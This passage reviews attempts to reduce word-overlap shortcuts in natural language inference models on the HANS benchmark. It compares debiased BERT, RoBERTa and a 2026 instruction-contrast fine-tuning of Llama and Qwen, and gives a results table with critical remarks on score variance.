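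*UNMASK* reports accuracy above 97% on HANS entailments for nearly every method, but its other figures don't support this. With group weights, BERT scored 65.0% overall and averaged 36.5% on the three groups of non-entailments, which implies about 93.5% on the entailments, down from about 99%. That is still a smaller loss than the inversions caused.

Changing the pretrained model mattered more than debiasing. RoBERTa with ordinary training scored 80.5% on the overlap templates, 25 points above the best debiased BERT. Giving errors extra weight helped BERT but made RoBERTa worse. Even with the best product method, RoBERTa scored only about 40% on the non-entailments where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.

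Larger language models can also take the warning in words. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI examples. For each example they computed three losses: $L_0$ with the ordinary prompt, $L_+$ with an added instruction to use the full meaning of both sentences, and $L_-$ with an added instruction to go by word overlap. The training minimises

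$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - \gamma L_-)$$

with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 1. The minus sign penalises the model for finding the correct answer likely under the bad instruction. At test time the prompt contains neither instruction.

| Model and training | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 99.9% | 39.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama, good instruction in the prompt | 98.9% | 42.3% | 91.7% |
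| Llama, all three losses | 98.7% | 47.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, ordinary | 99.2% | 45.1% | 92.8% |
| Qwen, good instruction in the prompt | 99.5% | 43.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen, all three losses | 99.0% | 50.3% | 92.9% |

*The MNLI scores use two labels, so they are not comparable with the three-label scores elsewhere.*

The gains of 8.3 and 5.2 points came with almost no loss on entailments or MNLI. Gao and colleagues give no spread for the HANS scores. BERT's scores varied by 37 points between runs, so the smaller gain is hard to trust, although fine-tuning a larger model may be more stable. The good instruction also describes the same shortcuts that HANS tests, and both models still accepted about half of the inferences they should have rejected.
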